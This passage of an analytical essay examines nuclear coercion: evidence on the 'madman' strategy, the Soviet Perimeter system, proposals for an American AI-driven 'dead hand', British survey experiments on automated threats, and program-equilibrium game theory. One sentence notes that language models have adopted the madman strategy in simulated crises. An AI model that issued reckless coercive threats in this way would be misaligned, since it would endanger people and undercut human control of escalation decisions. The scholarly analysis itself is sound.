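Four cases can't establish the theory, as McManus acknowledges. Saddam and Qaddafi were also far weaker than the United States, which could by itself explain the attacks on them. She replies that Washington would probably have tolerated more provocation from weak leaders if it had not seen them as mad. This is plausible but untestable. A bigger limitation for nuclear bargaining is that her one clear success came before nuclear weapons existed. It is much easier to believe that a leader would accept a conventional war over one region than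 the destruction of his own country.

### Evidence from many leaders

McManus also tested the strategy statistically in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2019). She used news reports to measure how strongly leaders had a reputation for madness, and compared this with what happened to them a year later. McManus (2020) corrected an error in the paper's variable for relative military power, which changed some of the results.

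Her test of general deterrence covers 62,384 observations, each a pair of leaders in one year. In about 0.7 percent of them, one leader started a militarized dispute with the other by threatening, displaying or using force. Leaders with a slight reputation for madness were about 1.4 times as likely to become targets as leaders with none. A strong reputation had a much larger effect, with a coefficient of 0.90 compared with 0.17 for a slight one.

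This result held up when she changed the measure of madness, left out American news sources or compared only similar leaders. But it depends heavily on a few leaders, and Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influenced the deterrence results. Governments and newspapers may also be more inclined to call a leader mad when a confrontation is already coming, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Measuring reputation a year earlier reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

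In her second test, McManus examined whether the target of a dispute responded with a threat or force of its own. Targets did so in about 42 percent of 759 cases. They responded more often when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation made no clear difference overall, but it made a response less likely when the leader's country had less than about 40 percent of the two countries' combined military capabilities. McManus concludes that a reputation for madness mainly helps militarily weak leaders who seem only slightly mad. She suspects that greater power makes the assurance problem worse, because a target has more to fear from a strong madman who might attack later.

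The finding about strong reputations is fragile. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes involved an initiator with a strong reputation. The harmful effect disappears when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years, or when she keeps only disputes in which the initiator wanted to change the status quo, which are the closest to compellence. An early version of the research on the LSE blog (LSE 2017) found the opposite, with a 57 percent chance of a response to a "sane" initiator and a lower chance for a "really mad" one. A response is also an imperfect measure of failure, since a target might answer a threat and concede later, or ignore it and concede nothing.

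Experiments avoid the problem of cause and effect because the researcher decides who reads about a mad leader. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) reported five survey experiments that supported the strategy more clearly than most earlier work had. Perceived madness gave leaders a limited advantage over foreign adversaries. It also hurt them significantly at home, which could cancel out some of the gain, since an opponent may doubt the threats of a leader whose own public is turning against him. However, survey respondents are not in danger and don't have to deal with the same leader after the imaginary crisis.

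McManus (2025) reported in a newer research talk, *Crazy Like a Fox?*, that perceived madness makes threats more credible but promises of peace less so, especially when the reputation is very strong. This fits Schwartz's finding better than McManus's earlier results might suggest. Both now accept that seeming mad makes refusing a demand more frightening, but McManus questions whether it also makes complying more frightening, and by how much.

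### Recent leaders

Seitz and Talmadge regard Donald Trump's first term as further evidence against the strategy. In 2017 he threatened to "totally destroy" North Korea, while his defence secretary said the goal was not war. A year later he met Kim Jong Un and spoke of a special bond between them. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. But Seitz and Talmadge admit it was never likely to give them up, so this failure is weak evidence against the madman strategy in particular.

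Iran is a better example of the assurance problem. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and imposed severe sanctions, although Iran was complying. Seitz and Talmadge argue that Iran then had little reason to expect him to honour a new agreement. His threats were not always believable either. In June 2019 he ordered a strike after Iran shot down an American drone, then called it off at the last minute.

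The debate has continued in Trump's second term. The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman* reviews a history of the theory by Boys, who suggests that Trump may have embraced it again. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) describes repeated claims of impending peace with Iran, each followed by more military action, and contrasts Trump's open, regular use of the strategy with Nixon's selective, secret use. Both pieces are commentary, and neither tests whether the threats worked. McManus had already advised Trump to stop praising the strategy in public, because opponents have to think the madness is genuine.

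Russia's war in Ukraine is harder to judge. The Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* reports a count of 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024, about one every eight days. Some commentators think the threats were bluffs that still limited Western help for Ukraine, while others worry that ignoring them could lead to nuclear war. If the threats did limit Western help, they worked as deterrence, but they don't show that Russia could compel anyone to give something up. They may also have worked through ordinary fear of escalation rather than a belief that Vladimir Putin was mad.

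### Conditions for success

Seitz and Talmadge are right that successes are rare, but the Sudetenland crisis and the British reaction to Khrushchev suggest that the strategy is not hopeless. Whether it works seems to depend on the answers to six questions, which apply equally to a president and to the language models that have adopted the strategy in simulated crises:

- **Does the target notice the signal and know what it is about?** The target has to connect the behaviour to a specific demand, and a secret or delayed signal makes this unlikely.
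- **Would a sane actor be unlikely to behave in the same way?** If most sane actors would put on the same show, the target learns very little from it.
- **Does the extreme behaviour seem limited to this issue or to being refused?** If not, the target has little reason to think that conceding will make it safer.
- **Does the target believe the actor can stop, and will stop, once it gets what it asked for?** Earlier punishment of a target that complied is strong evidence against this.
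- **Can the target live with conceding?** Even a believable threat may fail against a government that thinks giving way would ruin its position.
- **Could anyone hold the actor back?** If advisers, allies or the public can do so, the target may expect them to step in before the threat is carried out.

It is hard for one actor to convince opponents both that it is mad and that it will stop making demands once they concede. The best evidence of genuine madness is a long record of extreme behaviour on many issues, but that record also makes it hard to believe that the next concession will be the last. An actor that has always been reasonable can more easily promise to stop, but its opponents will suspect that the madness is an act.

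## Handing the launch decision to a machine as a commitment

A madman has to convince his target both that he doesn't care about survival and that he will stop when the target concedes. A machine seems to avoid this problem because it can be built to disregard survival without being volatile. It resembles Ellsberg's blackmailer with abnormal payoffs, and its designers can limit it to responding to a single provocation. Whether this would work depends on how commitments work in general.

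### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to show they mean what they say. A leader sinks costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, and can't recover the money whatever happens. He ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he doesn't follow through. In Fearon's example, the leader's own public would punish him for backing down, a penalty that political scientists call audience costs.

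Both kinds of costly signal can distinguish a resolved leader from a bluffer because, as *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains, an unresolved person is unlikely to accept the cost. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind.

The payoffs from the game of chicken show why neither is enough for a nuclear threat. Suppose state A spends 0.5 on mobilising its forces and B still refuses its demand. A must then choose between backing down (−1) and war (−100). The 0.5 is lost either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. Mobilising may show that A cares a great deal about the prize, but hardly any prize would justify a payoff of −100.

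A public threat does change the choice, because the public's anger makes only backing down worse. If this audience cost lowers the value of backing down from −1 to −6, A's leader should stand firm as long as the chance of B standing firm is below 6 percent, instead of 1 percent. But if he knows that B will stand firm, he should still back down, because war is worth −100. An audience cost could make him choose a nuclear exchange only if it exceeded 99, which would make it about as bad as the war itself.

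If an automatic launcher works as announced, it removes A's option to back down once B refuses, rather than penalising A for backing down.

### The doomsday machine argument

In the final version of their study, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a computer won't take into account whether using nuclear weapons would be irrational or ruinous unless someone programs it to. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who called giving a computer the power to carry out a commitment perhaps the most extreme form of tying hands. A leader can also commit by delegating launch authority to officers, putting missiles on a hair trigger or threatening in public, but these all leave the decision to a person, who has strong reasons not to launch.

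The best-known version of the idea is the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which goes off automatically if anyone attacks the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. Nobody can switch it off, and Strangelove explains that this is what makes the threat convincing.

Schwartz and Horowitz require only that the target sees some chance that the threatener has built such a machine and switched it on. In the chicken example, if the machine would certainly fire after a refusal and never fire otherwise, B should concede once it thinks there is about a 2 percent chance that the machine is on. A claim to have switched on such a machine could therefore be a powerful threat even if the claim is probably false.

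But people still have to choose to build the machine, switch it on and leave any override alone. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that leaders may be reluctant to do this. A machine that is certain to fire after a refusal is like a brinkmanship threat with a 100 percent risk, so switching it on is worthwhile only if A is more than 99 percent sure that B will concede.

B can do the same calculation. Instead of asking whether A's leader would launch, it now has to ask whether he would switch on a machine that makes sense only if B is almost certain to give in. The credibility problem has moved to an earlier decision, where it is probably smaller, because a leader can more easily persuade himself to accept a gamble than certain destruction.

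### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is the closest anyone has come to building such a machine. Khrushchev had talked as early as 1959 of rockets that would fire automatically, but *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) dates the design to the 1970s. Perimeter was meant to keep the Soviet arsenal usable even if a sudden nuclear strike killed the people who could order a launch.

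Public accounts differ on some points, but most describe a sequence like this:

1. The leadership activated the system, probably only in a crisis in which it feared losing the ability to command its forces.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors found signs of one, the system checked its communications links to the military leadership. According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, it would shut down if the links still worked and a period of probably 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack. The designers assumed that in this case someone was still alive to order a counterattack.
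4. If the links were dead, the system passed launch authority to the crew of a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The crew, which Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, puts at three officers, would fire small command rockets. These would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles that had survived.

Most writers call Perimeter semi-automatic because the machinery determined whether an attack had taken place and who now had authority, but officers had to fire the command rockets. A West Hawaii Today (2012) article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, likewise calls it "partially automatic". Blair wrote that it allowed thousands of warheads to be launched automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. His description is compatible with the others if the automatic part came after the officers had acted. The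 officers were a safeguard only to the extent that they felt free to refuse, which no outsider can know.

The system entered service in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today, though some American writers date it later in the decade. It may still exist. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that it works and has been improved.

### Why Perimeter was a poor tool for blackmail

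Perimeter was a defensive system that could act only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil and the leadership had gone silent. Few people would doubt that a state in that position would want to retaliate. Perimeter addressed the doubt they might have about whether the state still could, with its leaders dead and its communications cut.

A blackmailer has the opposite problem, because everyone knows he can launch but nobody believes he would do so over a province. A machine would help him only if its trigger were something well short of a nuclear attack, such as the other side's refusal to withdraw its troops. The Soviet Union is not known to have attached Perimeter to any such demand, so we can't tell from the system's history whether automation helps win concessions.

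Secrecy limited Perimeter's value even as a deterrent. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character complains that the Soviets' doomsday machine has no point if they keep it secret. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The launches looked like an unremarkable test, but Blair explains that the Soviets were exercising Perimeter. He described the system in the *New York Times* in October 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

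Still, Perimeter may have done some good even while it was secret. If Soviet leaders trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they had less reason to launch at the first warning of an attack. This benefit depended on what Soviet leaders believed and did not require American leaders to know that the system existed.

Two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, claim in *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019) that Perimeter also changed American behaviour. They write that after the United States learned of the system, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If so, this would be a rare case of an automated system influencing an opponent. But they don't say when this happened or how they know that Perimeter was the reason. A state might also spare enemy leaders because it needs someone to negotiate an end to the war.

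### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin mentioned Perimeter because they wanted the United States to consider building its own system. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, published their article in August 2019, and it drew mostly critical replies.

Lowther and McGiffin feared that what they call attack-time compression would leave a president too little time to understand an attack, choose a response and send the order before the command system failed. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND Corporation engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes between launch and impact.

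Lowther and McGiffin considered four solutions. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when it had warning of an attack, or put missiles close to its opponents to give them an incentive to negotiate. The fourth option was to have the president choose responses in advance and have an AI detect an attack, select the appropriate approved response and direct the forces. This system would go further than Perimeter because it would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, without waiting for an explosion or a loss of contact with the leadership.

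Horowitz, one of the critics Field interviewed, objected that a country with a secure second strike doesn't need to respond quickly, because it can always retaliate later. He also warned that people tend to trust automated systems too much. Lowther and McGiffin answer the second-strike argument by saying that a second strike can happen only after someone has carried out a first. This is true, but a faster launch would save the people targeted by that first strike only if the prospect of it deterred the attack.

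Lowther (2019) gave a better answer two months later in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. Surviving missiles are useless if the order to fire them can't get through, and he doubted that either the peacetime communications network or its stripped-down wartime backup would last long enough. He also complained that critics demanded perfection from AI while tolerating human mistakes, and said the AI system was only one of four options.

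His point about communications is serious, but it supports a narrower system than the one he and McGiffin proposed. Perimeter addressed the same weakness by passing on the leadership's authority only after the leadership had gone silent. A state worried about broken communications could copy that design, or improve its communications, without letting software decide that an attack is under way and respond before anything has exploded.

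Five years later, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin described the system in more detail. In peacetime, a new president would work through possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of his earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. For any task that used AI, several differently designed algorithms would have to agree before the system passed on their assessment. If they disagreed, a person would step in.

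They say that this avoids giving AI decision-making authority, which is true in manual mode. In automatic mode, the president has decided in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, but software decides whether an attack is happening and which kind it is. If the software is wrong about either, the president's careful choices won't prevent the wrong response.

The follow-up article also proposes using the system as a bargaining tool. In a crisis, the president could switch it from manual to automatic and tell the adversary that any strike would bring an automatic response, in order to encourage restraint. This is tying hands in Fearon's sense, and unlike Perimeter it would be public. But the president could presumably switch the system back, which weakens the commitment. The threat to answer a nuclear attack with a nuclear attack is also fairly believable already, so automating it adds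 less than it would for a state making demands.

### Testing automated threats on the British public and MPs

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) suggest that an aggressor might use automation to protect a conquest. No state has tried this, so they tested the idea with three preregistered survey experiments in Britain.

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin, still in power, has invaded Estonia. He threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. One version of the threat involves no automation, while in the other he announces that AI systems will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions,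 British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed that he gave the order, and in the automated version the system is on.

The researchers measured credibility by asking respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They measured effectiveness by asking whether respondents would support Britain joining in the use of missiles or strike aircraft. They also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO did not cross the line. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

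| | 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text say who makes the final decision? | Yes, Putin or a computer | No | No |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
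| Perceived chance of accidental use | Up by over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

The 2023 survey gives the clearest support for the doomsday machine argument. Credibility rose, and the share of people strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line was 20 percent when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was not. But Schwartz and Horowitz report that between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it. Opinion this divided would not give a leader anywhere near the 99 percent confidence he would need to switch on a machine that is certain to fire.

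The increase in perceived accident risk is also a problem for the argument, because it makes complying look more dangerous, not just refusing. In the chicken example, B concedes only if 101*r* > 2 + 99*s*, where *r* is the risk from refusing and *s* is the risk from complying. If *r* rises by 12.3 points and *s* by 13, the left side rises by about 12.4 and the right side by about 12.9, so automation would make B slightly less likely to concede. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might instead encourage the target to back down. That makes sense if backing down would end the crisis and get the machine switched off, but not if the machine would stay on afterwards.

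The respondents did become less willing to defy the threat, so they evidently did not reason like B. They may have assumed that giving way would end the danger, or the more frightening scenario may have made them more cautious. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. An earlier version of the paper reports that changes in credibility explain a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to defy the threat, so most of the effect may have other causes.

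The 2025 preprint by Schwartz and Horowitz also describes a comparison that the published article mentions only in a note. Before seeing either nuclear threat, respondents read a version in which Putin warned NATO not to cross a line but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent of them thought that crossing the line would probably lead to nuclear use, and 54 percent supported crossing it. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, 56 percent thought nuclear use was probable and 45 percent supported crossing. A leader could therefore get a good part of the effect by making the threat explicit, without building an automated launch system.

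For the 2024 public survey, the researchers removed the sentences that named Putin or a computer as the final decision-maker, because a real system might well have an override. Automation still made the threat more credible, but the fall in support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant. People may have given way in the first survey because the text had ruled out human control, but the difference between the two results could also be due to chance.

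### What the MPs' answers show

The MPs matter most for policy, and their answers don't fit the theory well. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent for both threats (the preprint gives 38.5 percent for the ordinary threat and 39.1 percent for the automated one). They put the risk of an accident at 26.3 percent for the ordinary threat and 28.2 percent for the automated one. Neither difference was significant, yet MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated.

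Nine percentage points in a group of 117 is about ten people. Whether automation or the explicitness of the threat had the larger effect depends on how the answers are grouped. On the original seven-point scale, automation shifted average support by only 0.18 points, while moving from the vague warning to an explicit nuclear threat without automation shifted it by 0.39. If the answers are reduced to support or no support, automation had the larger effect, accounting for about nine of the 13.3 percentage points by which support fell between the vague warning and the automated threat.

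The preprint appears to use one-sided statistical tests, which check only for a change in the predicted direction. This is defensible for predictions registered in advance, but it makes results easier to call significant. The shift of 0.18 points has a p-value of about 0.04, but a two-sided test would give about 0.08, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The evidence for the nine-point fall is stronger. Its p-value is about 0.01 in the preprint and 0.02 in the published article, which is consistent with a switch to a two-sided test.

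Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs backed away from a threat they found no more credible. One is that MPs may have guessed that both threats were equally likely to be carried out but felt less sure of that guess when a computer was in charge, partly because nobody can reason with a computer as they would with a person. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that someone unsure whether God exists should believe anyway to avoid the worst outcome.

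Extra uncertainty shouldn't matter to someone who weighs only average outcomes, because a risk that is equally likely to be 19 or 59 percent is as bad, on average, as a risk of exactly 39 percent. The explanation therefore works only if MPs dislike not knowing the odds, as many people do. The comparison with Pascal has a problem too, because someone who reasons like Pascal should already back down at a 39 percent chance that Putin himself would order a nuclear attack.

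The other possible explanation is that MPs thought voters would forgive them more easily for giving way to an unprecedented machine than to an ordinary threat from Putin. In that case, the machine would work mainly by giving the target an excuse to concede. This fits the earlier finding that a believable threat can fail if the target finds conceding unacceptable. It also suggests that the advantage might not last, since a second automated threat would not be unprecedented. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

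Several features of the design limit what it can show about a real crisis. The text told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine was on, which in reality would be one of the first things a government tried to find out. Each MP also saw both versions, in random order, and could have guessed what the researchers were comparing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this rarely distorts results. Most MPs are not nuclear experts, and they were answering a hypothetical question rather than deciding whether to put a real city at risk.

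The threat was also closer to deterrence than to compellence. Putin wanted to stop NATO from using its aircraft and missiles, not to make it hand something over. The paper notes, however, that the threat could also be seen as compelling NATO to abandon its promise to defend Estonia. It predicts that automation will help with both kinds of threat, even though compellence is generally harder. None of the three experiments compared the two.

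Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. Only the 2023 survey shows both effects clearly. The 2024 survey of the public supports the claim about credibility, and the MPs' answers support the one about backing down. The journal article is more careful. It calls the evidence "somewhat inconsistent" and concludes from the MPs' answers on credibility that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited.

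### A fixed trigger or an AI that negotiates

Putin's imaginary machine launches if it detects a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and it can't be persuaded or intimidated into holding back. An AI with the discretion to bargain could back down. The claim that computers don't care about the consequences of nuclear war probably doesn't apply to such an AI, because it is hard to see how it could bargain well without taking those consequences into account.

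The table compares three machines, using the payoffs from the chicken example. The chances are illustrative and show what the target believes.

| Machine | Chance of launch if the target refuses | Chance of launch if it concedes | Does the target concede? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger that is probably switched off | 9% | 0.1% | Yes |
| AI that weighs costs and nearly always backs down | 1% | 0% | No |
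| AI that acts partly at random | 5% | 4% | No |

The fixed trigger makes the target concede even though the target thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the trigger is on and, if it is on, a 90 percent chance that it would fire. The random AI is more likely to launch than the cautious one but has no more bargaining power, because conceding hardly reduces the danger. The random AI would make this target concede only if the chance of a launch after a concession were below about 3 percent.

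One weakness of a fixed trigger is that its owner has to announce what will set it off, so the opponent also learns what won't. NATO could, for example, send ground troops to Estonia or supply weapons without using a missile or a strike aircraft. The preprint by Schwartz and Horowitz suggests that such loopholes may matter less than one would expect, because explicit nuclear threats also reduced public support for military action that Putin's warning did not literally cover. However, a military planner would probably examine the wording more carefully than a survey respondent.

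The trigger also can't accept a compromise that its designers didn't foresee. If NATO offered to ground its aircraft in return for a partial Russian withdrawal, someone would have to rewrite the conditions, and an opponent who knew they could be rewritten would have less to fear from them. An AI with discretion could accept the offer immediately. But the opponent could try other offers, arguments or delays, and might persuade the AI to settle for much less than its owner had demanded.

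This limits how far the British results apply to an AI negotiator. If MPs gave way partly because nobody can reason with a computer, a machine that answers arguments and makes counteroffers would not have that advantage.

A state might try to get both benefits by connecting a fixed trigger to the missiles and using a separate AI to negotiate. The negotiator could then say truthfully that it had no power to stop the launch. But this has the same problem as Schelling's black box. If the negotiator could report to the trigger that the target had complied, it could also report this falsely and call off the launch without a concession. If it couldn't, it could offer only the terms that the state had written in advance.

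## What the other side can know about a machine

Unlike the respondents in the British experiments, a real target would have to work out whether an automated launch system was on. The machine's owner, in turn, can't see how much risk the target would accept before conceding. Software changes what each side can learn about the other, but both still have reasons to mislead.

### Why the two sides can't simply ask

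In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys part of what they could have divided. Suppose two states are bargaining over $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each $20. War is then worth $30 to each state, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31. But if each state is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no split can give both that much.

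Fearon argued that ignorance alone can't explain such disagreements, because the two states could share what they know and find a bargain that benefits both. They don't because each has private information, about its forces or how much it cares about the issue, and a motive to misrepresent it. In his model, if a state loses and risks nothing by making an announcement, the other side should make the same demand whatever it hears.

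His example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning did little to change German leaders' minds. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have said much the same thing if it had been bluffing.

A nuclear challenger has the same difficulty. In the earlier example of brinkmanship, each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the challenger stood to gain 10, and it knew that the target would lose 10 by conceding. Suppose the challenger instead believes that the target would lose between 0 and 40 by conceding, with every value equally likely. If the challenger threatens a 4 percent risk of disaster, a target that stands firm loses 40 on average, so the challenger expects every target to concede and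 expects to gain 10. But if the true range is 0 to 80, half of the targets stand firm. The challenger then gains 10 half of the time and loses 40 on average the other half, so overall it loses 15 on average.

| Risk after a refusal | Average result if the target's cost is 0 to 40 | Average result if it is 0 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −5 | −7.5 |
| 2% | −5 | −12.5 |
| 4% | +10 | −15 |
| 8% | +10 | +10 |

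Schelling's advice to use the smallest risk that works is hard to follow when the challenger doesn't know what works. The challenger loses with small threats in both columns because too many targets refuse. Doubling the risk to 8 percent solves this if the range ends at 80, but if it ends at 160, the challenger loses 35 on average. The challenger can't rely on asking the target how much it would lose by conceding, because every target would name a high figure.

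A good AI analyst might narrow the range by studying the target's past decisions. But a target that knew this would have a reason to act tougher than it was, even in disputes it cared little about.

### What is different about software

The target has to judge the machine. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a research organisation's summary of a talk on autonomous weapons, focuses on the weapons' potential speed and the potential loss of human control. An opponent may see some evidence of speed in exercises, but human control is much harder to observe.

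Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that a secret uranium enrichment programme needs large, obvious equipment, while a weapon's autonomy is mainly in its software. An autonomous weapon may look the same as a remotely operated one, and autonomy may be only a setting. Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* quotes Horowitz as saying that arms control for such weapons would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques."

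Arms control inspectors would want to know that a person can stop the weapon, and finding one override is enough to prove it. A blackmailer has to prove that nobody can stop it, which is probably harder, because inspectors who find no override may have missed a few lines of code or an officer with secret orders to cut a cable.

This doubt hurts owners who have really given up control. Suppose the target would lose between 0 and 40 by conceding, and it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the owner has kept a hidden override and would use it. The target then treats the announced 4 percent risk as 2 percent, and half of targets stand firm. An owner without an override loses 15 on average. An owner with one can cancel the draw after a refusal and gains 5 on average. Owners do better by bluffing than by committing, so the target is right to be suspicious.

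A reputation could reduce the doubt. Fearon noted that even statements that are easy to make can become credible if states are likely enough to meet again in similar situations. Suppose a target starts with a 50 percent belief that the owner never cancels the machine's draws and a 50 percent belief that he cancels half of them. After seeing three draws go ahead, it should be 89 percent sure that he never cancels. But if the owner then installs new software, the old draws may be weak evidence of what the new version will do, and outsiders may not even know that the software has changed.

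Updates weaken assurance too. A machine may have stopped every time the other side met its demands, but its owner can replace it next year with one that makes larger demands. Fearon treated this kind of problem as a separate cause of war. Two states may agree about each other's strength and still fail to settle, because one can't trust the other to keep the bargain.

Copying software is also easier than understanding a leader. An opponent that stole a copy could test threats, offers and arguments on it before using any of them. Suppose one message in a thousand would persuade the machine to drop its demand. A diplomat who could send only one message would almost certainly fail, but an opponent that tested 5,000 messages on a copy would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that worked.

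Rehearsing against a copy is much less useful when the machine simply draws lots. The opponent can learn the odds from the copy, but the owner wanted the opponent to know those anyway. The opponent still can't predict the next draw, unless the software produces its "random" numbers from a formula and the opponent also has the starting value.

A state that suspects its machine's software has been stolen can change the software, but it then loses whatever reputation the old version had. If it leaves the software alone, the stolen copy stays accurate. A state that relies on its machine's record therefore has a reason to leave known weaknesses unrepaired.

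### What disclosure gives away

An owner could try to remove the target's doubts by showing it the machine's code. States have faced a similar choice about whether to reveal other military secrets. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if its forces attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved.

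Fearon reports that almost all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. Japan might have brought the Russians to a deal by sharing its information. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the Japanese army, and explaining in detail how Japan expected to win could have ruined the plan.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) models this problem. Country 1 offers to divide a territory, and Country 2 accepts or fights. Country 2's army is either strong or weak, and it has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 knows neither the army's strength nor where the weak point is, and it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Inspectors who came to measure the army's strength would also find the weak point.

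Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side would lose 20 by fighting a war, and a strong army would win 80 percent of the time. War is worth 60 to a strong Country 2, so after an inspection Country 1 would offer it only 60. If Country 2 then lost 15 to an attack on the weak point, it would end up with 45, so it is better off refusing the inspection. If Country 1 thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer and the two countries fight, even though both could have disclosed everything truthfully.

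Launch software would have weak points, such as gaps in its sensor coverage or false signals it would accept as real. An owner who published the code to prove his commitment could be showing the target how to disable the machine.

Cryptography offers a partial way round this. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes a commitment scheme in which a sender transmits a string that fixes a choice without revealing it, then later reveals the choice and proves that it is the one he fixed. A state could commit to an entire program this way and prove after a crisis that the program it reveals is the one it committed to. But the target needs to know what the program does while deciding whether to concede. It also cannot tell from the string which program controls the missiles.

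The owner could instead reveal only part of the machine's behaviour. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) studies a cautious player who judges each move by the worst outcome that could follow. In a simple example, this player avoids moving left until the other player truthfully reveals what it would do afterwards. The cautious player then moves left because the disclosure has ruled out the outcome it feared, and the other player gets 3 instead of 2.

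A nuclear challenger might do best to disclose the code that shuts the machine down after a concession. This would address the target's fear that conceding won't end the threat, and it might reveal less than disclosing how the machine detects a refusal or decides to fire. But the target would still need proof that no other part of the software could restart the threat.

### Programs that read each other

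If both sides used machines, each machine might be able to read the other's code before acting. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) works out what this could achieve, starting with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

In Tennenholtz's version, the players submit programs that can read each other. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most the payoff from mutual defection, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called a set of programs with this property a program equilibrium.

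He then proved more generally that programs of this kind can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing their strategies, as long as each player gets at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the most it can secure when everyone else is trying to keep its payoff down.

In the game of chicken, a state that faces an opponent certain to stand firm can still get −1 by conceding, so its threat point is −1. Suppose both states submit a program that concedes if the other program is identical and otherwise stands firm. Both then concede and get 0, an outcome that isn't stable in the ordinary game. But outcomes in which only one side concedes also satisfy Tennenholtz's condition, since that side gets exactly −1. Reading each other's code would therefore make a peaceful draw possible, but it wouldn't settle who should concede.

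Comparing the texts exactly is also dangerous in this game. If one program contained an extra space, the texts would differ, both machines would stand firm, and each side would lose 100. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players would lose only their chance to cooperate.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, considered Tennenholtz's equilibrium too fragile to be likely in practice. He replaced the comparison of texts with simulation. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. The chance of cooperating without simulating stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that without a shared source of randomness, programs that simulate each other can't support the full range of outcomes in Tennenholtz's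 result. Rival militaries would need a source that neither could predict or tamper with.

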